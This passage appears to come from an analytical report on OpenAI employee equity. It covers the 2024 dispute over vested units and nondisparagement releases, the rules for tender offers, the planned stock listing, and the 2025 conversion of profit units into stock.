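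Rivals can now make more attractive offers without paying more. *How Startup Equity Works* (GTMnow, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at an offer price of $83. Anthropic can therefore offer recruits stock with a daily market price, while OpenAI's shares remain unlisted. An employee who wants cash soon might give up a somewhat larger amount of unvested OpenAI stock for $2 million of Anthropic stock.

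Outside offers also help people who never take them. After more than 20 people left for Meta, OpenAI responded with bonuses for about 1,000. Jochem and colleagues similarly found that companies that lost an executive raised the pay of those who remained by 11% on average. Staff can use a rival's interest to win more money from management. But if management pays it in unvested equity or in instalments, staff also have more to lose by leaving over anything other than pay.

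## The 2024 dispute over cancelling vested equity

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose their vested units. To keep them, they had to sign a release, and OpenAI's version included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI withdrew that demand within a week of the first press report, and says it never cancelled anyone's vested units. The threat still seems to have kept most former employees quiet.

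### What leavers had to sign

When someone resigned, OpenAI sent a letter telling them to sign "a release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep their vested units. If the signed release did not arrive in time, the Aestas agreement (the holding company's contract with its members) cancelled all of the person's units as of the day they left and required them to return any profits paid out since then.

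A "release of claims" normally means a promise not to sue over things that have already happened, and employers often buy one with severance pay. The General Release that OpenAI gave departing employees in 2024 asked for two promises. Employees gave up legal claims, including claims over whistleblowing and retaliation. Beyond the usual promise not to sue, they also agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about OpenAI, its directors or its investors. The second promise covered only statements made in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", but it had no exception for true statements and no end date.

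Leavers also had to keep the terms secret forever from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and they were liable if any of those people talked. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the units and recover its legal costs. In return, leavers kept their vested units and got nothing else.

A former employee could probably have privately warned a director of the nonprofit without breaking these terms, since a private warning is hardly calculated to harm a company's reputation. But the directors were not parties to the release and might have counted as third parties, and someone with millions of dollars at stake might not have wanted to take the risk.

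Employees had seven days to sign the release before it lapsed, even though the Aestas agreement allowed 60. The news site Vox, which obtained the documents, found this deadline in two cases. One employee asked for another week to review the papers, but OpenAI insisted on the original date. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

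### Cancelling units and blocking their sale

One former employee refused to sign the first version and went to a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead sent papers stating that, unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

Cancellation took the units away permanently. Someone shut out of tender offers still owned the units and any profits they might one day pay, but had almost no way to sell them, because a private sale also needed the company's consent. In early 2024 OpenAI had no profits to pay out and no prospect of a stock-market listing, so a leaver who needed money might have seen little difference between the two penalties. But OpenAI's valuation has risen more than tenfold since then, and someone whose units had been cancelled would have missed all of that increase.

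The threat to block sales is also consistent with OpenAI's statement that it had never taken back vested equity because, as Vox pointed out, the company could make units nearly worthless to their owner without cancelling them.

The Aestas agreement also let the company cancel the units of a member, whether or not they had signed the release, if it removed them for "Cause" or because it judged in good faith that their continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. Vox described this as a power over anyone the company dismissed. The agreement's wording required more than dismissal, but the company could plausibly argue that a public critic's membership was materially adverse to it.

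The company could also buy out any former employee at any time, at "Fair Market Value". Even a fair price would have cost the seller any later rise in value. Some former employees were worried and asked whether OpenAI could buy them out at $0, the fair market value they had reported to the tax authorities when they received their units, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0. The tax filings gave the units' value on the day they were granted, so they would have been weak support for a $0 buyout years later.

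### From Kokotajlo's refusal to OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign the release. He was prepared to forfeit all his vested equity, worth about $1.7 million, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald.

Replying to a forum post by simeon_c that suggested raising money for him, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He explained that he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, though he was not yet sure what he would say. Even after refusing, he was still bound by the confidentiality duties he had accepted when he joined.

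In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published on 17 May, Piper (2024) revealed the lifelong terms and the threat to vested equity. A spokesperson responded that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. Asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson said only, "This statement reflects reality."

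Altman apologised the next day, writing that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox published the documents on 22 May. Altman, Jason Kwon (strategy chief) and Brad Lightcap (operating chief) took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting that day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

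On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also released them from their promises not to disparage it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The release therefore excluded people whom OpenAI had promised not to disparage in return, who were probably more senior staff with the leverage to negotiate.

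Kokotajlo resigned in April, so his 60 days could not have ended before 31 May, and the memo came before they ran out. His case therefore does not show whether OpenAI would have carried out the threat if the press had not learned of it.

The memo did not cover who could take part in share sales, and former staff kept asking about this. One wrote to OpenAI that he did not yet feel "safe from retaliation against us via our vested equity", and asked whether the company would ever exclude people from tender offers. An employee who resigned in June told Altman in a company-wide chat channel that his trust in the leadership was "completely broken", CNBC reported.

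Later that month OpenAI promised former staff, including those who had joined competitors, the same sales limits as current staff. It also said it would not enforce any term that forced people to sell at fair market value, and would rewrite its documents to match, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024).

### What the executives knew

Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month before the story broke. But Kwon had signed the exit letter, which is short and states in one plain sentence that leavers must sign a release to keep their vested units. Lightcap had signed the release. Vox reported that Altman's name appears three times on the April 2023 Aestas agreement.

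The signatures are stronger evidence against Kwon than against Altman. The cancellation clause is on page 51 of a dense contract, and chief executives often sign long contracts their lawyers prepared. Altman's signature proves that he had the chance to learn about the clause.

In an April 2025 declaration supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov stated that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the agreements and how involved he was (Fortune, 2025). At an all-staff meeting, Altman had denied knowing about the clause, according to Futurism. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a rival, and his accusation was mainly his own inference from the denial and the signed documents. The court refused to admit the former employees' brief, partly because it made factual claims that did not help with the legal questions then at issue.

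When Musk's case came to trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Former directors testified that they had removed him in 2023 over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Their decision is relevant to how far staff could rely on management's promise not to use a power it had written into its contracts, but it does not establish what Altman knew about the exit agreements, which became public six months later.

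### Whether the terms were enforceable

OpenAI withdrew the terms before a court ruled on them. The main argument against them is that they lacked consideration. A new promise normally binds someone only if they get something new in exchange, and departing employees received only units that had already vested. The employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that clawing back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

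OpenAI could have answered that staff never owned the units unconditionally, because accepting them meant accepting a duty to sign a release. According to its exit letter, that duty came from the grant agreements, and the Aestas agreement required a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company".

That answer is much stronger for an ordinary release than for the one OpenAI used. An employee who had agreed to give up past legal claims could not easily have guessed that this included a lifelong ban on disparaging the company. A court might well have upheld the duty to sign a simple release but struck out that ban.

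The outcome could also have depended on which state's law applied. Aestas was a Delaware company, and Delaware's courts give businesses wide freedom to set the terms of their contracts. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie*, decided in January 2024, the state's Supreme Court let a partnership withhold money from former partners who had joined competitors. But the release was under California law, which protects employees more. California forbids employers to make people sign a release before paying wages they are owed. The arrangement was legally vulnerable if vested units count as wages, but it isn't clear that they do, because they are a claim on profits that may never exist.

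OpenAI had also kept former staff who joined competitors out of its official tender offers, which raised a separate problem because California restricts non-compete agreements. One lawyer told CNBC that there was a "plausible argument" for a lawsuit. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, thought OpenAI was being aggressive but was far from alone, since private companies usually keep wide discretion over their shares. A federal ban on non-competes could have strengthened the case, but a Texas court struck it down in August 2024 before it took effect.

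Federal labour law protects employees who discuss pay and conditions. The National Labor Relations Board found in *McLaren Macomb* (2023) that an employer can break this law just by offering a severance agreement with broad secrecy and nondisparagement terms. OpenAI's release had an exception for rights under that law, which would have helped the company defend it. The law gives managers little protection, and a warning about the dangers of AI may not count as a discussion of working conditions.

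Whistleblower law has a similar gap. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who represented Kokotajlo's group without charge, told the New York Times in the report carried by the NZ Herald that it typically protects people who report illegal acts. Much of what worried safety researchers was legal. The release did let former staff give information to government agencies, but they gave up any money an agency might win on their behalf.

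In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements discouraged people from reporting to the commission. Several senators wrote to the company about its treatment of employees who raised concerns. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect staff who report AI dangers to the authorities, even if no law has been broken, and would stop employers from using contracts to remove that protection.

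Even a former employee with a good case had reasons not to bring it. The release required disputes to go to private arbitration, where the losing side would normally pay the winner's legal costs. A win would not have set a public precedent.

### How an unused threat affects people

Suppose an employee leaves under the old terms with $3 million in vested units and $500,000 in other savings. The employee guesses that if they refuse to sign, there is a 20% chance that OpenAI cancels the units and a 30% chance that it only bars them from share sales, which would halve the units' value to them. If they sign and then criticise the company, they guess there is a 40% chance that they would lose the units and pay $400,000 in legal costs.

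| Choice | Possible loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and stay silent | none | 0 |
| Refuse to sign | 20% chance of $3 million, 30% chance of $1.5 million | $1.05 million |
| Sign, then criticise | 40% chance of $3.4 million | $1.36 million |

An employee who has nothing critical to say loses nothing by signing, so the threat doesn't affect them. Someone who values the freedom to speak at $200,000 will sign, and the threat adds that amount to their cost of leaving. Someone who values it at $2 million will refuse and face an expected loss of $1.05 million. In general, *R* is the smaller of the value a person puts on speaking freely and the expected loss from refusing. The threat therefore imposes the largest loss on people who want to leave in order to speak out, who may be the ones a board most needs to hear from.

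The gamble feels worse than its expected loss of $1.05 million suggests, because the units make up about 86% of this employee's wealth. Kokotajlo estimated a similar share for his own units. Economists often make the simple assumption that every halving of wealth is equally painful. Under that assumption, the employee would give up about $1.5 million to avoid the gamble.

OpenAI's record of never cancelling vested units should lower these odds only a little. According to Vox, most former employees gave in and signed, so the company had few chances to carry out the threat. If three people had refused and each had faced a 20% chance of cancellation, the chance that none lost units would still have been 51%.

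Before May 2024, the terms probably did more to stop people from speaking after they left than to stop them from leaving, because many seem to have learned the full terms only as they were leaving or from the press. The release was secret, and the grant documents mentioned only a release of claims. Once the terms were public, every employee could consider them before deciding whether to resign, but OpenAI dropped them within days.

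The secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to interpret a former employee's silence. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post, listed former staff who had taken influential jobs elsewhere and asked anyone not bound by such terms to say so publicly. The list included Paul Christiano, then at the US government's AI Safety Institute and now a director of the Foundation.

### What remains of the power

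The 2024 memo was a written promise to named people, and anyone who relied on it would have a good argument if OpenAI broke it. The June promises were weaker on some points. Current staff would still come first if people wanted to sell more than investors wanted to buy, and CNBC noted that the new policy did not mention the rounds in which OpenAI had let current staff donate equity to charity.

OpenAI has not published the contracts for the shares and RSUs that replaced the units, so outsiders cannot check whether leavers still have to sign a release or whether the company can cancel vested stock for misconduct. Based on the old contracts, the details to look for are how the company defines "cause", what a release has to contain, and who decides whether a former employee may sell. Disputes may also stay out of public view, since OpenAI's *Arbitration Agreement* for job applicants shows that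 it still uses private arbitration in at least some of its dealings with workers.

Events since 2024 suggest that OpenAI really did back down. Clark (2025) reported in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* that former employees were among those due to sell about $6 billion of shares in 2025. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, still holds equity from his earlier job at OpenAI.

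Andrew Ho's case is a more direct test. In July 2026, within hours of announcing that he had left OpenAI after eight months as a researcher, he wrote that the leading AI companies were overvalued and urged former colleagues to sell if they could. He kept about $700,000 of vested shares, but told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he cannot sell them until OpenAI lists on the stock market and a further waiting period ends. This may just be the usual wait before new grants can be sold, and there is no sign that OpenAI was punishing him. Still, most of his wealth depends on a company he has publicly called overvalued, and he told Roytburg that he worries about what will happen to it.

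## Tender offers: who may sell, how much and when

Until OpenAI goes public, staff who want cash for their vested equity depend almost entirely on tender offers. Wilson, citing The Information, reports that by June 2026 the company had completed at least eight share sales in five years and staff had received more than $9 billion. A sale that August added about $7 billion. Because OpenAI sets the terms of each sale, it determines *S*, the value of any right to sell that an employee loses by leaving.

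### How a sale works

OpenAI first agrees a price with one or more buyers, often the price from its latest funding round. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) reports that SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, offered $210 a share in late 2024, in line with the $157 billion valuation from that October's round. Buyers sometimes pay more. The October 2025 sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion, up from $300 billion in a funding round earlier that year.

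OpenAI then decides who is eligible. Sellers must hold vested equity and meet the two-year wait. Goldman's source counted the wait from the date of the grant, but Clark wrote that sellers had to have spent at least two years at the company. The difference matters to someone who wants to resign after 18 months. If the wait runs from the date of the grant, that person can leave and still sell the vested part six months later. If OpenAI counts years of service, the same person can never sell in a tender offer and has a strong reason to stay for another six months. The wait more likely runs from the grant, since most reports describe a minimum time holding the equity.

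According to exit documents that CNBC saw in 2024, OpenAI could also exclude former employees from sales if they did not comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI".

Eligible people receive the offer with confidential information about the business. In past sales this included detailed financial data and details of unannounced negotiations with Microsoft. They then have a few weeks to decide how much to sell, up to a limit per person. In 2025 they had from early September to the end of the month, according to Channelchek's *OpenAI Expands Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500B Valuation*.

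If current and former employees offer more stock than the buyers want, OpenAI has to turn some of it away. In late 2024 SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion, but the eligible stock was worth $2 billion. OpenAI assured current employees that they could each sell up to the $10 million limit, but assured former employees of only $2 million each. Suppose current employees had offered $1.4 billion of stock and 60 former employees had offered $10 million each. Current employees would have sold everything they offered, and the former employees would have shared the remaining $200 million, or about $3.3 million each.

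CNBC reported that OpenAI told staff it would try to hold a sale about once a year, depending on company and market conditions. The sale planned for late 2023 was still pending when the board dismissed Altman, and OpenAI then gave staff an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to decide whether to sell, according to HR Katha's *No change in OpenAI’s tender offer plan for employees* (2023).

### The sales so far

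OpenAI held its first tender offer in mid-2021. The table lists the later sales with known terms. A dash means the figure is not public.

| Date | Price or valuation | Total | Buyers | Sellers | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2023 | about $27 billion | – | outside investors | – | probably $10 million, or $2 million for former staff |
| November 2023–March 2024 | $86 billion | – | investors led by Thrive Capital | – | probably $10 million, or $2 million for former staff |
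| November–December 2024 | $210 a share, $157 billion | $1.5–1.6 billion | SoftBank | about 400 eligible | $10 million |
| 2025, by mid-August | $300 billion | $1 billion | SoftBank | – | – |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX, T. Rowe Price | more than 600 | $30 million |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | about $7 billion | OpenAI | – | – |

The 2023 valuation comes from The Information. The limits in the first two rows are uncertain because CNBC reported them for "at least two" of the first three sales without saying which. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported in mid-February that the $86 billion sale was complete, but OpenAI's own document gives March as the end date. Former staff usually sold after current staff, which may explain the difference.

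SoftBank had agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of shares in the late 2024 sale, according to Goldman's source, who spoke a week before the deadline. Most later reports put the sale at $1.5 billion.

The October 2025 sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion, according to two reports from the day it closed, Ghaffary's *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX* (2025), for Bloomberg, and Newsio's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025), which reprints a CNBC story. Some websites give other valuations. The $300 billion figure is from the earlier funding round and SoftBank's separate $1 billion purchase, which Clark reported.

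Sources also give two valuations for the August 2026 sale. Wilson wrote in June that OpenAI was planning a sale at $730 billion, while Calcalist put the completed sale at $852 billion. Both figures imply the same share price, because $730 billion was OpenAI's valuation before its March funding round and $852 billion includes the $122 billion it raised in that round.

Only six of the sales OpenAI had completed by June 2026 have known dates, including the one in 2021. Wilson counts eight sales in total, so the dates of at least two are unknown. Some of these may have been separate sales for former staff.

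OpenAI bought the shares itself in August 2026, so it no longer had to find an outside investor before staff could sell. Directors normally have to approve a company's purchase of its own shares, so a board in a dispute with management might be able to hold back the next sale, or reassure staff by promising one.

### How former staff gained equal access

In the first three sales, OpenAI divided sellers into groups. Current employees sold first, with a limit of $10 million in at least two of the sales. Former employees typically sold months later, with a limit of $2 million in those two sales. OpenAI kept people who had left for competitors out of the official offers. They could sell only in private deals with OpenAI or with investors it had approved in advance.

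In an internal document obtained by CNBC, OpenAI said that letting current staff sell first avoided delays and showed how much they wanted to sell before the company committed itself to terms for leavers. It said it kept people at competitors separate because the law required it to give all buyers and sellers in a tender offer certain information, some of it commercially sensitive. A spokesperson said that everyone eligible had been able to sell at the same price, wherever they worked. That answered complaints about price, but the main disadvantages for leavers were the lower limit on how much they could sell and the delay.

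CNBC reported that in June 2024 OpenAI ended the separate limits and stopped excluding people who worked at competitors, though current staff kept priority in oversubscribed sales. The SoftBank purchase later that year was the first known sale under the new policy. Goldman noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, seemed to qualify. Former staff also took part in the sales of October 2025 and August 2026, so OpenAI appears to have kept its promise for at least two years.

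Larry Albukerk, whose firm EB Exchange helps technology workers sell shares before their companies go public, told CNBC that penalising leavers also damages morale among current staff, because "employees are going to become ex-employees". Staff who expect to leave within a few years already have reason to care about the rules for leavers.

OpenAI also controls when staff can donate equity to charity, and donating can reduce their taxes. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025) reports that the company let current and former staff donate again in November 2025, about 18 months after first telling them to expect a donation round. For someone who plans to give most of their shares away, that delay may matter more than the limit on sales.

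### What unequal access costs a leaver

A hypothetical researcher has $10 million of vested shares, all held long enough to sell, and wants the cash. In this example, OpenAI holds one sale a year, the share price stays level, and the researcher would accept 10% less to avoid waiting a year. If the researcher stays, they can sell all $10 million in the next sale.

| Rules for someone who leaves | What the leaver can sell | Worth to the researcher ($ million) | *S* ($ million) |
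|---|---|---|---|
| Same limit as current staff | $10 million in the next sale | 10.0 | 0 |
| Same limit, but the next sale is oversubscribed | $2 million in the next sale, $8 million a year later | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| $2 million limit | $2 million in each of five sales | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| $2 million limit, with each sale six months later | $2 million in each of five sales | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| No access until a listing in five years | $10 million after five years | 5.9 | 4.1 |

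If a rival's offer exactly replaces the researcher's unvested equity and leaving puts none of the vested shares at risk, *S* is the whole cost of leaving. That cost is zero with equal access, but $2.2 million with a $2 million limit and a six-month delay. The hypothetical engineer would have forfeited less than that in unvested equity after two years.

Equal access lowers the cost only to the extent that staff expect it to last. If the researcher thinks there is a one-in-five chance that OpenAI will return to the $2 million limit with a six-month delay, *S* is about $450,000. Researchers who think the share price will rise by more than 10% a year would rather hold their shares, so a lower limit costs them nothing.

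Limits on how much leavers can sell cost them more during a dispute that could lower the share price. If a leaver with $10 million in shares could sell only $2 million and the price halved after the first sale, they would have $2 million in cash and shares worth $4 million. A colleague with the same holding who had stayed and sold everything would have $10 million in cash.

### Why staff sold less than they could in 2025

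OpenAI authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion in October 2025, but staff sold only $6.6 billion. According to Newsio, an anonymous source told CNBC that people inside the company saw this as a vote of confidence in its long-term prospects. Ghaffary's source, also anonymous, gave a similar explanation. OpenAI had good reason to favour that explanation, and neither report cites a survey of the people who kept their shares.

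The sale fell short partly because OpenAI had raised the allowance from the $6 billion it originally planned. The final total was 10% above that original figure.

The company had also raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million. Moneywise's *600 OpenAI employees scored $6.6 billion in a single day* reports that the old limit had frustrated top researchers, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that investors asked for the change. Both rely on the same Wall Street Journal article, and both explanations may be true, since a higher limit let researchers sell more and investors buy more.

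About 75 people sold the full $30 million, according to the opening of that article, republished in The Currency's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*. Together they received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. Under the old limit they would have sold at most $750 million. The limit clearly kept some of them from selling more, and confidence in OpenAI does not explain why they stopped at $30 million. Some put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that commit money to charity.

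The other sellers received about $8 million each on average, far below the limit. More than 600 people sold, probably most of those eligible, since only equity granted before the autumn of 2023 qualified and OpenAI had about 750 employees that November. If the $10.3 billion was the most that eligible people could sell within their limits, those below the limit sold just over half of what they could.

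They had several reasons to keep the rest. Some had already raised cash in earlier sales. PPU holders typically owed no tax until they sold, and anyone who expected another sale within a year could wait for a better price. The share price rose by up to 46% between October 2025 and the March 2026 funding round, with a smaller rise if OpenAI issued new shares in that period. Someone who held back $10 million of shares in October could therefore have sold them for up to $14.6 million the following August, if that sale's rules allowed it.

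Anthropic's staff also sold less in early 2026 than the $5–6 billion that investors reportedly wanted to buy, possibly because some expected a better price after a listing, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese-language report that relays The Information. Reluctance to sell therefore seems to come at least partly from a rising market for AI companies. Outsiders also can't tell from sales figures whether employees are confident in the managers or only in the share price.

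### Whether repeated sales keep people or free them

Employees who have sold shares in repeated tender offers depend less on their jobs. Someone with $30 million in the bank no longer needs a salary and can afford to forfeit a few million dollars of unvested stock. But the sales can also make unvested equity more attractive, because staff can expect to turn it into cash.

Suppose a recruit is choosing between $4 million of OpenAI equity and $3 million of stock in a listed company. If OpenAI never held sales, the recruit might discount its equity by 30%, to $2.8 million, and choose the listed company. If a yearly sale reduces that discount to 10%, the OpenAI equity is worth $3.6 million to the recruit, who chooses OpenAI. Current staff with outside offers face the same comparison. According to Wilson, Javier Avalos, who runs the private-market data firm Caplight, told The Information that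 companies feel "a lot of pressure to provide liquidity" once staff have been fully vested for a while.

Employees with vested shares have less reason to stay for the next sale than they did before June 2024, because former employees can now expect to sell in it too, unless it is oversubscribed. Employees still have reason to wait if they doubt that they will be allowed to sell after leaving, or if they have equity that will vest in the meantime. They may also want to see the price before deciding whether to leave, so some resignations could come just after a sale closes even if the sale did not cause them.

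The balance differs between long-serving staff and newcomers. OpenAI had just over 2,000 employees in December 2024 and roughly 4,000 in 2025. If the two-year wait still applied in August 2026, about half the workforce or more had joined too recently to sell. Newcomers have large unvested grants and no cash from share sales, so the prospect of future sales gives them a reason to stay. People who joined before 2023 may have sold in four or more rounds, and the next sale matters less to them unless OpenAI has given them large new grants.

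OpenAI has not published how many people leave after each sale, so the overall effect on retention is unknown. Clark and Ghaffary both describe share sales as a way to retain staff, which is the usual view among start-ups. That view is most plausible for 2025, when Meta was offering OpenAI's researchers very large pay packages and many of them had no other way to turn their equity into cash.

### The planned listing

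A stock market listing would eventually end OpenAI's control over who can sell. In June 2026 the company filed confidentially for a listing, sending draft documents to the US securities regulator for review before making them public. Altman told staff that month to expect a listing "within the next year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026) reported that by the end of June OpenAI was considering a delay to 2027 because Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion.

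In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*, 2026). Brockman said in early November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). The most recent report, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (1 December 2026), puts the listing in the first half of 2027. It also reports that weak investor interest had led OpenAI to lower its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Staff who kept their shares in August to wait for the listing still have a large paper gain at that valuation, but they have also seen that investors may not pay what OpenAI asks.

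Staff will probably not be able to sell on the first day of trading. Companies that list usually agree a lock-up with their banks, which stops existing shareholders from selling for a set period, commonly 180 days. OpenAI has not announced any lock-up terms. With a 180-day lock-up, staff could sell from late September if OpenAI listed at the end of March 2027, or from late December if it listed at the end of June. By then they would have gone 13 to 16 months without a chance to sell, unless OpenAI held another tender offer first.

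A lock-up normally covers both current and former employees, so it would not raise *S*, but it would expose both groups to a fall in the share price. Moneywise reports that many dot-com employees saw their shares collapse around the turn of the century before they were allowed to sell. If OpenAI's board announced a costly safety decision during a lock-up, staff would see the effect on their wealth every day and could protect it only by pressing the board to change its mind. Before a listing, the price changes only when investors negotiate a new deal, so the loss from a board decision would be harder to see.

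Once the lock-up ended, anyone with vested shares could sell them on the market without OpenAI's permission. Former employees might find selling easier than current ones, because listed companies commonly let staff sell only in certain weeks of each quarter to prevent insider trading. *S* would then be zero or slightly negative, and resigning would no longer put an employee's access to cash at risk.

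## Conversion to ordinary shares and what it gave staff

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI exchanged its employees' profit participation units for stock in the new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The conversion removed the cap on what staff could earn from their equity and gave them shares that can be listed on a stock exchange, but it gave them very little say in who runs the company.

### What PPU holders received

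In May 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "moving to a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" (quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*). When the exchange closed, board chair Taylor announced it in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) but gave no terms for staff. OpenAI describes the result only in general terms, saying that all holders own "the same type of traditional stock", which gains value in proportion to the company. The restructure removed the profit caps for everyone, including investors, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

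OpenAI has not published the rate at which units became shares. Units sold for $210 in late 2024, when the company was worth $157 billion, which implies the equivalent of about 750 million units in total. Donovan reports in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* that the new company can issue up to 17.87 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares, so holders probably received many shares for each unit. The number of shares per unit makes no difference if it was the same for everyone. The conversion would matter if it changed the staff's combined stake in the company, but OpenAI has not published what that stake was before.

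The terms matter most to employees who resigned after OpenAI announced the conversion but before it exchanged their units. National Law Review says disputes with them could arise, because a unit capped at ten times its original value could be worth much less than an uncapped share.

The "same type of traditional stock" may also not carry the same rights, since the company can issue preferred as well as common shares. Preferred shares usually entitle investors to get their money back first if the company is sold at a low price. If the investors who put in $122 billion in March 2026 have that right and OpenAI is later sold for $200 billion, they would take $122 billion, although they own only about 14% of the company, and everyone else would share $78 billion. OpenAI has not disclosed whether its preferred shares work this way. If they do, staff with common shares would benefit fully from a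 rise in the company's value but lose more than these investors if it collapsed.

Removing the cap helped some employees far more than others. The table compares four $2 million grants at the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November 2026, assuming the old cap was ten times the value of the grant. The table doesn't account for new shares issued since each grant, so it overstates the gains.

| Valuation at grant | Worth with a tenfold cap | Worth without a cap |
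|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (2021) | $20 million | $125 million |
| $86 billion (early 2024) | $20 million | $29.1 million |
| $157 billion (late 2024) | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| $500 billion (October 2025) | $5 million | $5 million |

The employee from 2021 gains more than $100 million from the change. For someone who joined in October 2025, the cap would have made no difference until OpenAI was worth $5 trillion. The early employee's gain may be smaller than the table shows, because prices in past share sales suggest that OpenAI did not apply the cap to units that people sold.

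### Vesting, selling limits and the move to RSUs

Employees' vesting schedules very probably carried over to the new shares. Companies that replace one kind of equity with another usually keep each person's schedule, and there are no reports that OpenAI vested everyone's units at once. OpenAI dropped the vesting cliff for new employees that December but left the rest of the schedule in place.

OpenAI also kept control over sales and donations. In the November 2025 charity donation round, weeks after the exchange, staff had fewer than 20 business days to decide, the minimum American rules require for a tender offer, according to *Openai employee equity donation charity rounds share valuation*, a copy of a report from The Verge. The short notice left some with fewer units to give. Andrew Ho, the researcher who resigned in July 2026, still cannot sell his vested shares.

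Vested units probably became shares in October, and new grants since January 2026 have been restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises to deliver shares later. It is unclear what replaced unvested units. OpenAI could have issued RSUs or restricted shares, which employees own from the start but lose if they leave too early. Employees can usually vote restricted shares while they vest, but RSUs carry no vote until the company delivers the shares.

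### How much of the company staff own

OpenAI attributes 47% to staff and investors together. National Law Review puts current and former employees' share at about 26%, which leaves about 21% for investors.

Even the 26% overstates what staff owned. *OpenAI Sets Aside Employee Stock Pool Worth $50 Billion* (Sen, 2026), citing The Information, divides it into $80 billion of vested equity, which is 16% of the company at a $500 billion valuation, and a pool for staff grants worth another 10%. Unvested grants presumably come out of the pool.

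In May 2026 *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, a copy of a WIRED report on the Musk v. Altman trial, put the employees' holding at about 25% of shares. This is probably October's figure of 26%, rounded. New investors had since bought about a seventh of the company, which would have reduced the employees' share to about 22% unless OpenAI had enlarged their pool.

A few people own much of the staff's equity. After the March 2026 funding round, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion, the vested equity would have been worth about $117 billion. Brockman's stake of almost $30 billion is about a quarter of that. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who has since left, estimated his own stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). If both stakes are fully vested, the two men own nearly a third of the vested staff equity. Altman, who heads the company's management,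 has no equity, as Fore notes, so he would have no votes of his own in a shareholder ballot.

### Who can appoint and remove directors

The Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock, so it would still appoint every director and could remove any of them even if new share issues cut its stake from 26% to 5%.

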